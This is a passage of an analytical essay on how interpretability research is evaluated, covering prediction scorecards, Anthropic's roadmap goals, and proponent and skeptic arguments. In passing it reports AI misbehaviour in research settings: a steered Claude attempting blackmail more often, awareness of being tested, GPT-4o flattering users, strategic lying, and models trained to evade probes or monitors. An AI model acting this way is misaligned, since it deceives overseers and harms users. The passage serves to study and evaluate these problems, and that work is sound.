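| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Met |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Met |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | Not met |
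| 5 | Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | Not met |
| 6 | Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | Not met |
| 7 | Find and manually fix a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | Not met |
| 8 | Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | Not met |
| 9 | Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | Not met |
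| 10 | Make arbitrary edits, not ones suggested by looking at the features | 5% | Not met |

Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't, where $p$ was his probability. The total is the number of items met minus the sum of the probabilities:

$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and he began to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety research did.

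The score only weakly supports that. If the items were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a 33% chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things, and the combination that occurred was the most likely one. The standard deviation of the score was about 1, so −0.74 is an ordinary result. He also published the scoring rule with the result rather than with the predictions.

Casper applied a stricter standard to item 6 when he scored the paper than he had set in his original list. In the list, he said that finding and fixing such a behaviour "would be a win", and added that it would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. When he scored the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the item. A commenter pointed to the paper's steering experiments, and Casper replied that he hadn't counted them because they had no baseline. Under the original wording,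 there was at least a case for counting them, and doing so would have raised the score from −0.74 to +0.26.

Casper's demand for a baseline is reasonable and much the same as Marks's. But if whether a score is positive or negative depends on how its author reads one item, that item wasn't precise enough. The list also gave no credit for showing that SAEs work on a large commercial model. Another commenter considered that result important, and outside researchers could not have tested it.

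The Manifold question gave the field another year, until 26 May 2025, to publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Since the first three had already happened, this required five of the other seven. An April 2025 copy of the question showed a 16% chance. The question resolved to "no" on 2 June, after its creator said he presumed this hadn't happened and invited objections. The answer would have been the same whether the field had managed none of those seven or four of them. Casper had said that items 4 and 5 wouldn't really be interpretability, so the question partly measured something other than interpretability.

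Item 7 is still the most interesting of the ten, because Casper thought achieving it would show that an SAE provides a generalisable understanding of the network. The closest attempt so far was in Anthropic's auditing game, but the 2025 agents succeeded only with an SAE trained on the planted documents.

### Three scorecards

A scorecard is meant to commit a whole field to a set of measures, rather than one person to one predicted outcome. Researchers published three scorecards in 2026. Fazl Barez of Oxford co-wrote all three, so the differences between them don't come from rival groups.

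Barez and colleagues, in their November survey, propose five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness* is whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.
- *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- *Stability* is whether the finding survives changes of seed, settings and wording.
- *Causal validity* is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
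- *Human interpretability* is whether people can use the explanation, for instance to predict what the model will do or to fix its errors.

Researchers are supposed to define the behaviour and the criteria for success first, and then report all five dimensions, including those with poor results. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. The scores can also depend on other choices, such as which control behaviours to include. They define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and the controls. If ablating a feature changes the target by 6 points and each of three controls by 1, its specificity is $6/9 = 67\%$. With twelve such controls, it is $6/18 = 33\%$. Researchers therefore have to choose the controls in advance too, because otherwise they could pick controls that give the score they want.

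*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, from May, sets three requirements for a claim. It must be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning repeated runs find the same mechanism; and predictive, meaning it implies something about cases nobody has examined yet. The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three requirements.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
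|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are broad judgements without numerical thresholds, and a rating for a family is weak evidence about any particular finding. A claim about a feature can be falsifiable if somebody states what ablating it should do.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* evaluates findings by what people can do with them outside interpretability research, using two axes. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague suggestion to full implementation details. *Validation* is how much evidence shows that the action works. The paper puts Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit at the low end of both, as groundwork for others, although the circuit reproduced most of the model's performance. It puts Anthropic's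 analysis of activations in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the high end of both, although the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

SHIFT shows how the three can disagree about a single result. It removed gender from a classifier of professions by ablating SAE features that a person judged irrelevant. Casper considered it good evidence that SAEs could be useful on a practical task, and it was his model for item 3. Applying the scorecards to it gives roughly the following:

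| Scorecard | Criterion | SHIFT's features |
|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions | Attribution faithfulness | Partly shown, since the ablations worked as a group |
| | Completeness | Good but not full: 88.5% accuracy overall, 76% for the worst group |
| | Stability | Doubtful, because SAEs with different seeds learn different features |
| | Causal validity | Good: the probe relied less on gender and still recognised professions |
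| | Human interpretability | Good: a person could tell which features to remove |
| Three requirements | Falsifiable | Yes: the ablation could have failed to help |
| | Reproducible | Doubtful, for the same reason as stability |
| | Predictive | Yes, for male nurses and female professors, whom the training data left out |
| Actionability | Concreteness | High: ablate these features |
| | Validation | Fairly high, but deleting gendered words worked better |

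One disagreement is over the random seed. If an SAE trained with a different seed produced different features, the claim that the original features are the model's own concepts would be harder to defend, and SHIFT would fail the reproducibility requirement. An engineer who only wants a fair classifier could look through the new features and choose again. The problem would therefore barely affect a rating on the two axes of actionability, although the paper's more detailed criteria include whether findings generalise across seeds.

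The other disagreement is over baselines, and I think it matters more.

Deleting words such as "she" and "Mrs" made SHIFT's success look less important. The three requirements would not have revealed this because they don't mention rival methods. Barez and colleagues ask for baselines, but the examples in their protocol, such as random directions and single neurons, all use the model's activations. Only the actionability checklist includes a direct question about whether a method beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.

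None of the three scorecards includes thresholds for success. Unless researchers set them before a study, they can decide afterwards whether 76% completeness is a success.

### Goals for 2026 and 2027

Companies have also set goals with dates. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, included one due on 1 October 2026 called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Claude should behave. Under this goal, Anthropic's assessments of its models' alignment would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and the company would check its methods by testing them on intentionally misaligned models. It would publish the findings in system cards or Risk Reports.

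On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It said interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also used model organisms to challenge its arguments that its models were aligned, but "not as extensively as we had intended". None of the goals now on the list mentions interpretability.

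Anthropic met its interpretability goal, but this is very little evidence of progress in the field. A system card could meet the goal by including one finding from an SAE, whether or not the finding was right or new. The tests on misaligned models would have been more informative, but Anthropic fell short of its plans for them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the roadmap's goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable". The interpretability goal was achievable but not very ambitious.

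The same roadmap has a better model for such a goal. Anthropic committed to building a method of attacking its own safeguards that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It then compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had specified beforehand whom the method had to outperform and by what standard, so it could have failed. An equivalent goal for interpretability might be to find, by a given date, more of a fixed set of hidden behaviours than the best black-box tools do.

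In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately said he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years (2030–2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". The 2027 deadline applies only to the company's goal, so missing it would not show that his longer-term forecast was wrong.

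As of November 2026, the 2027 goal is still open. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". Checking whether the goal has been met would require a list of problems, a minimum detection rate, a limit on false alarms, and a way to separate problems found through interpretability from those that ordinary testing would also have found.

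The field is well short of the target, judging by the closest available evidence. In the blind audits, AI agents with white-box tools usually missed the hidden behaviour. But those behaviours were planted, and the audits didn't measure everything Anthropic's own auditors can do. Without a definition of success, Anthropic could reasonably cite its system cards at the end of 2027 to claim it had succeeded, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

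The share of a model's concepts found so far bears more directly on ambitious interpretability. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share at 3% or less. This share would make a poor target because nobody knows the true total and an SAE can always produce more features by splitting the ones it has.

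Another Manifold question is whether, by the end of 2027, anyone will intentionally train a model costing more than $30 million to be more mechanistically interpretable. Traders put the chance at 57% in September 2024, before the sparse-circuits paper and Steerling-8B showed that researchers will train models to be interpretable. The main uncertainty now is whether a developer will do it at that price. A "yes" would show that someone was willing to pay for interpretability, but researchers would still have to test whether they could understand the resulting model.

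## Which standards proponents and skeptics accept, and why

No test of interpretability has the explicit support of everyone in the dispute. The table shows where five researchers and two teams stand, based on what they have said or written. "Conditions" means they accept the test with conditions, and a dash means they have not stated a position. Readers can infer little about anyone's opinion from a dash, since most of these researchers and teams were writing about something else.

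| Test | Gao | Anthropic's interpretability researchers | Nanda's team | Marks | Greenblatt | Casper | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ from a random network | — | — | Accepts | Conditions | Conditions | — | — |
| Account for the model's performance | Accepts | — | Rejects | — | Conditions | — | — |
| Find a necessary, sufficient and small circuit | Accepts | — | Conditions | — | Accepts | — | — |
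| Predict the effect of an intervention | — | Accepts | Accepts | — | — | Conditions | — |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | — | Accepts | Accepts | — | — | — | — |
| Find hidden behaviours in a blind audit | — | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | — | — | — |
| Beat simple methods at a useful task | — | Conditions | Accepts | Accepts | Conditions | Accepts | — |
| Fix targets in advance | — | — | Conditions | — | — | Accepts | — |

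A row for proofs and estimates of accuracy would contain only dashes.

The Anthropic column combines several groups that may not agree. Its entry on simple methods reflects the views of Jack Lindsey, who leads a team of five there. The entry is based on a second-hand description of his approach, which he helped the DeepMind team write.

Only the DeepMind team rejects a standard outright. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that people should judge reverse-engineering by its payoffs on tasks, "not approximation error". This is a change for Nanda, who in 2023 cited the share of loss recovered as a strength of his copy suppression work. The team accepts circuits as evidence but gives them less weight when researchers describe the result only in the field's own terms. For example, it prefers a finding that steering with a vector increases blackmail to a finding that a feature is "causally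 meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of tests.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt agreed that language models have more structure than random models, but he wanted a much higher standard than that. For performance, he set the threshold at roughly 99%.

The column for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is blank because he named no test in his comment on the DeepMind post. He wrote that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left interpretability out of his paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for that reason. He called the team's disappointment "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's long commitment to the approach partly on a culture of "genius worship". He was judging the whole research programme, so it is hard to say which result would count against his view.

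Prediction is the standard that proponents and skeptics are most likely to share. Gao takes no position on it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, but his team used its nesting circuit to predict a failure and design attacks on the model. The DeepMind team says that a proxy task can be a prediction of this kind, and its examples include handcrafted attacks.

### The argument that understanding should have paid off by now

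The sceptics' argument from usefulness has three premises:

1. People who really understand how a model works should be able to do something important that simpler methods can't.
2. The field has had enough time and effort for this to happen.
3. It hasn't happened.

If all three are true, the field doesn't yet have much real understanding.

The usual reply to premise 1 is that basic science often takes a long time to become useful. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists four fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. He chose these fields because they did become useful, so we can't use the list to estimate how often a field without applications later finds some.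 Physicists had also confirmed many precise predictions before anyone built a bomb. These examples are therefore a reason not to demand applications from a young science, but it should still show that its findings are true.

Potts also says that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products eventually. So he accepts that understanding brings practical advantages and objects only to the deadline.

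Whether the field has had enough time depends on the method. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had only fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people. Greenblatt supports what he calls "industrial policy" for interpretability, funding promising work before it can compete, although he still cares about how the work compares in the end. The sceptical side of his dialogue with Nanda wanted any research approach to have either growing success on some task or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

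Sparse circuits are recent, so it is reasonable to argue that it is too early to judge them, but that defence is weaker for SAEs. In 2024, the DeepMind team working on SAEs would have predicted that they would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAEs did no better than a direction computed from one pair of prompts.

Interpretability has produced some useful results. Potts notes that in 2013, two researchers used a new attribution method for image classifiers to build a better one. He also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Both are gains in capability, however, and he says he has no success story in safety. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find but less relevant to reverse-engineering.

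*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues, by contrast, that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, and that the field mostly explains things after somebody else has discovered them. Its main example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalise. Researchers saw this happen before they worked out the mechanism. The post asks for counterexamples, and Gao's team has since supplied a small one by predicting from the circuit that its model would fail on long nested lists, then confirming that it did.

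The skeptics in Nanda's dialogue thought this post went too far because it extended pessimism about reverse-engineering to every use of a model's internals. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports their objection, since it came from working with internals but required very little reverse-engineering.

The argument from usefulness therefore gives good reason to think that reverse-engineering has not yet done much for safety, but much less reason to think that the field's findings are wrong, because a correct account of a small circuit may have no practical use.

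### The argument from stronger metrics

Gao measures progress by how strict a test the field's explanations can pass. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. On the strongest metrics that anyone can think of, every existing method scores exactly zero.
2. Such metrics can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker ones.
3. Newer methods pass stricter versions of the weaker metrics than older methods did.

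He concludes that the field is making progress and has plenty of room for more.

A score of zero can occur whether researchers are close to the goal or very far from it, so the zeros don't show that the goal is hopeless or how much work remains. If someone cut the error rate in Paulo and Belrose's test from about 20% to 1%, false activations would still outnumber real ones by about ten to one, and the score might stay close to zero.

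Weaker metrics help only if improving them brings the field closer to passing the stronger ones, which isn't guaranteed. The DeepMind team kept lowering the error of its SAEs, but this didn't show what the SAEs were useful for. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in his metrics too and replace them, which he considers normal in a healthy field. That seems right, but changing metrics makes long-term trends hard to track unless somebody also runs the old methods on the new tests.

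The biggest weakness is that passing stricter tests never shows how many remain. Suppose the field moves up one level of strictness each year and has moved up three so far. Those three years would look the same whether full understanding were five more levels away, which would take until the early 2030s, or fifty, which would take until the 2070s.

Gao's comparison with AI capabilities research, which also lacks a clearly defined goal, doesn't remove this problem. A model that solves half the problems on a coding benchmark can already write useful code, whether or not it is halfway to general intelligence. An explanation that passes a moderately strict test might not be useful to anyone yet, so its value depends much more on whether the field eventually reaches its goal.

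He thinks studying a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find the same patterns recurring inside models and use them to make their algorithms more efficient. He therefore thinks a method that can't scale to frontier models may still be critical, particularly if it lets researchers start with few assumptions about what they will find.

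This part of his case is testable. If he is right, explaining the second model should take much less work per behaviour than explaining the first. If it takes as much work or more, passing stricter tests on small models would be poor evidence that the field will ever explain a large one.

### The argument that full understanding is unattainable

The first commenter under Gao's post made the most direct attack on the goal itself:

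1. Full understanding requires all of a model's detail, because a hidden structure anywhere in the model could overturn an answer.
2. No person can hold that much detail.
3. An account that leaves some of it out is already pragmatic interpretability.

On this view, ambitious interpretability is either impossible or not a separate kind of research.

One reply to premise 1 is that people could store an explanation and look up the parts they need. If a model has a trillion weights and each line of the explanation covers a thousand of them, the explanation would fill 20 million pages at 50 lines a page. Nobody could read it all, but engineers already work on software that no single person has read in full. The commenter's point about hidden structure is still a problem for this reply, because someone who looks up 100 pages needs a reason to think that the rest don't matter.

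Ablation can provide such a reason, but only for the texts tested. When Gao's team froze everything outside the string-closing circuit, the model could still close strings, so nothing outside the circuit was essential on those texts. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own valid explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. In that case, researchers could understand a model's behaviour wherever they looked and still not know what it would do elsewhere. The indirect-object circuits that stopped working when the sentences changed are a mild example.

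Gao doesn't address premise 2 directly in his post, though he grants that full understanding might not be possible and says that research is about making big bets with big payoffs. Potts is more optimistic. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't discouraged by the harder problem. Nanda also compares the field to biology in his interview with Wiblin, but draws a more modest conclusion. He calls mechanistic interpretability "the biology of AI" and says neural networks may be too complex for anyone ever to understand fully. The comparison supports Nanda's position better, because biology has been very useful without a complete account of even one animal.

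Premise 3 is the weakest. The DeepMind team thinks that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It credits the field's successes to the legible structure and sees little progress on the heuristics. The team is willing to ignore the heuristics or just put a limit on their effect, whereas an ambitious researcher has to explain them. Two researchers might therefore have the same account of 90% of a behaviour, but one would put it to use while the other investigated the remaining 10%.

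The commenter's conclusion is also milder than the argument. The commenter likes most of the ambitious projects, wants them to continue, and thinks many are more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. The commenter mainly objects to justifying research by how good it would be to achieve something that is probably impossible. Gao can answer this to some extent, because he also expects partial understanding to help with debugging, but then he needs evidence of how much it helps.

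### Who should get credit for useful results

The DeepMind team lists several successes, including the discovery that models plan ahead and represent whether they recognise a name, and says all of them came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Ambitious researchers could claim these successes as early results of their programme, while pragmatic researchers could say they show the programme was unnecessary.

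The Sonnet 4.5 result gives the ambitious programme very little support. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been "basically fucking useless" for that result. The work also wasn't really interpretability by the DeepMind team's own definitions, because the researchers used the model's internals to control it rather than to understand it. The team still gives the field some credit, because interpretability researchers had the skills to do this and the team couldn't think of another method it expected to work better.

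By contrast, researchers found the features for recognised names with SAEs, a tool that the DeepMind team took up in the hope of making any activation interpretable. Without that ambition, SAEs might have attracted much less work. This is a good reason to credit ambitious research with a useful by-product, but not to think that full understanding is any closer.

Incomplete understanding can also cause mistakes that a simple test won't reveal. Nanda's example in the interview is the ROME paper from David Bau's group, which described a way to edit facts in a language model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model answered a question about how to get to the tower with train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the original fact. Later work found that the method may only add a new association that overpowers the old one. When a prompt mentioned the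 Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

Nanda still values the paper. He used it to show that several explanations can fit the same result, and that which one is correct can matter for safety. If a developer wants to release a model that has no knowledge of bioweapons, suppressing that knowledge isn't enough, because someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily.

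So how much credit a result deserves depends on the task. To suppress a model's recognition of a test during an audit, researchers needed a direction that worked and some checks for side effects. To show that a model no longer contains dangerous knowledge, they would need to know where the knowledge was and that no copy remained. Success at the first task doesn't show that partial understanding would be enough for the second, and the second task is closer to what ambitious interpretability offers.

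### Gaming the task

A proxy task can stop measuring progress when researchers try too hard to do well on it. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark but miss any model that lies strategically. The team recommends that researchers keep asking how their task might differ from the real goal, and change the task when it no longer tracks that goal.

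Lindsey avoids some of the danger by using tasks mainly as a final check. He finds them less helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. By the DeepMind team's account, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then attempted blackmail more often. Searching for whichever vector produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the researchers wanted to measure the rate of misbehaviour.

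They could legitimately optimise how well a vector suppressed the model's recognition of tests, but this didn't narrow the choice enough. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning a test without leading to blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further. Such a search carries its own risk. If each of 20 irrelevant vectors had a 5% chance of increasing blackmail through some side effect, the chance that at least one would do so is

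$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

This is why a final check should use a vector the researchers chose on other grounds. The DeepMind team also says the Sonnet vector may have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

In another project that Lindsey supervised, a team led by Christina Lu spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, with no precise goal. It found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to represent the character. The researchers then turned this into a task, testing whether fixing that direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. The DeepMind team thinks Lu's team might have found nothing if it had started with a task. But the DeepMind team also says Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so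 it advises most other researchers to stop after about two weeks if they can't find a task that confirms their insight.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that even careful use of tasks will distort the field. Work with a model's internals takes more resources than prompting but has to compete with it on the same metric, so the projects that survive will be those that do well on the metric, whether or not they teach anyone anything. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it argues may fail as both science and safety work because it can describe thoughts that the model never had.

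The concern about selection is reasonable, but the example is less convincing. The autoencoder raised the success rate in a blind audit, and auditors can test its descriptions before relying on them. The DeepMind team can also reply that a task can reward more than control. If the task is to predict what a model will do, researchers can't do well just by finding a vector that changes its behaviour.

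Choosing more realistic tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that prefilling a model's reply may work well now because current models don't check for it. The commenter would rather test methods on model organisms with knowledge of this technique, since more capable models will probably have it. Someone defending the team's position replied that they preferred a real model wherever one provides a good stand-in for the future problem, but accepted model organisms for narrow tests. Both approaches could mislead, because the property that matters may be missing from real models or take an unnatural form in model organisms.

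### Evidence, timelines and the next researcher

Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the evidence. Suppose two people both think that ambitious interpretability needs ten more years and would then have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, and that a pragmatic project has a 4% chance however soon dangerous AI arrives.

| | Chance of having ten years | Chance that ambitious work helps in time | Better choice |
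|---|---|---|---|
| Expects dangerous AI soon | 20% | 2% | Pragmatic |
| Expects it later | 70% | 7% | Ambitious |

No new result about circuits or SAEs is needed to explain why they make different choices.

The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help within two to five. It would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so its case doesn't rest entirely on short timelines. A commenter defending Gao's position thinks there may be more than a few years left and that AI systems could do much of the work. This commenter considers a project promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", even if its results look very limited today.

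The same commenter thinks ambitious work could be more useful in the long run, but presents this as a hope rather than a finding. Many pragmatic methods find a warning sign, such as a probe's score, which developers then try to reduce. This rewards models that hide the sign as well as models that lack the problem. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the problem could correct the cause instead, which might be harder for the model to hide.

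Another dispute is over how to allocate researchers. The DeepMind team thinks the next researcher should choose pragmatic work, partly because curiosity already attracts plenty of people to basic science. This argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, and the team admits it can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its members disagree about how much basic science to support.

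One critic in the comments objected to this way of choosing projects. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers to do so steers them away from the most important discoveries. The team says this might be true. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, in which case the field needs some people of each kind, but nobody has the data to say how many.

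If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, Potts would rely at first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, but he would also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. This is close to the DeepMind team's view that interpretability should be one safeguard among several, although Potts is much more hopeful about deep theory.

### Results that would change minds

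Some participants have said what would impress them. For others, it is possible only to infer which results would damage their argument.

| Position | Result that should weaken it | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple methods usually suffice (Nanda's team) | A complex method from ambitious work succeeds on an important task where standard methods have failed | Stated |
| Explanations miss what makes strong models strong (Greenblatt) | An explanation taken from a large model brings a small one most of the way to its performance on a hard task | Stated |
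| Interpretability has no success story in safety (Potts) | Mechanistic analysis plays a meaningful part in finding or fixing a serious problem that nobody planted | Stated |
| Circuits are steadily improving (Gao) | The techniques fail on existing models, or circuits stop passing stricter tests | Inferred |
| Mechanistic methods are harder to fool (Gao's defender) | Models learn to evade a mechanistic monitor as easily as they evade a probe | Inferred |

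Potts's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic analysis gave a warning of the problem or guided the solution. Potts says he would have been convinced that interpretability could work for safety if it had played a meaningful role.

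The closest case since then is probably that of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which answered an English message in Russian. A natural language autoencoder led researchers to faulty training data. The case meets part of Potts's standard, because nobody had planted the problem. But the tool doesn't reveal mechanisms, and older models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. The case is therefore better evidence that reading activations can help than that reverse-engineering can.

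The evasion test would be especially informative because it addresses the main reason to prefer a mechanistic account when a simpler signal already works, which is that the account may be harder to evade. Researchers could train some copies of a model to misbehave without triggering a probe and others to misbehave without triggering a circuit-based monitor, with the same amount of training for each. If the circuit-based monitor kept catching misbehavior through much more training, pragmatic researchers would have a practical reason to want deeper understanding. If both failed at about the same rate, ambitious researchers would lose one of their better arguments.

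Gao doesn't say in his post what result would persuade him to give up, and Hendrycks doesn't say in his comment what would persuade him to reconsider. Gao could make his position easier to test by saying when he expects his techniques to work on an existing model and how strict a test the resulting circuits should pass. Hendrycks could likewise name a task on which success would change his mind.
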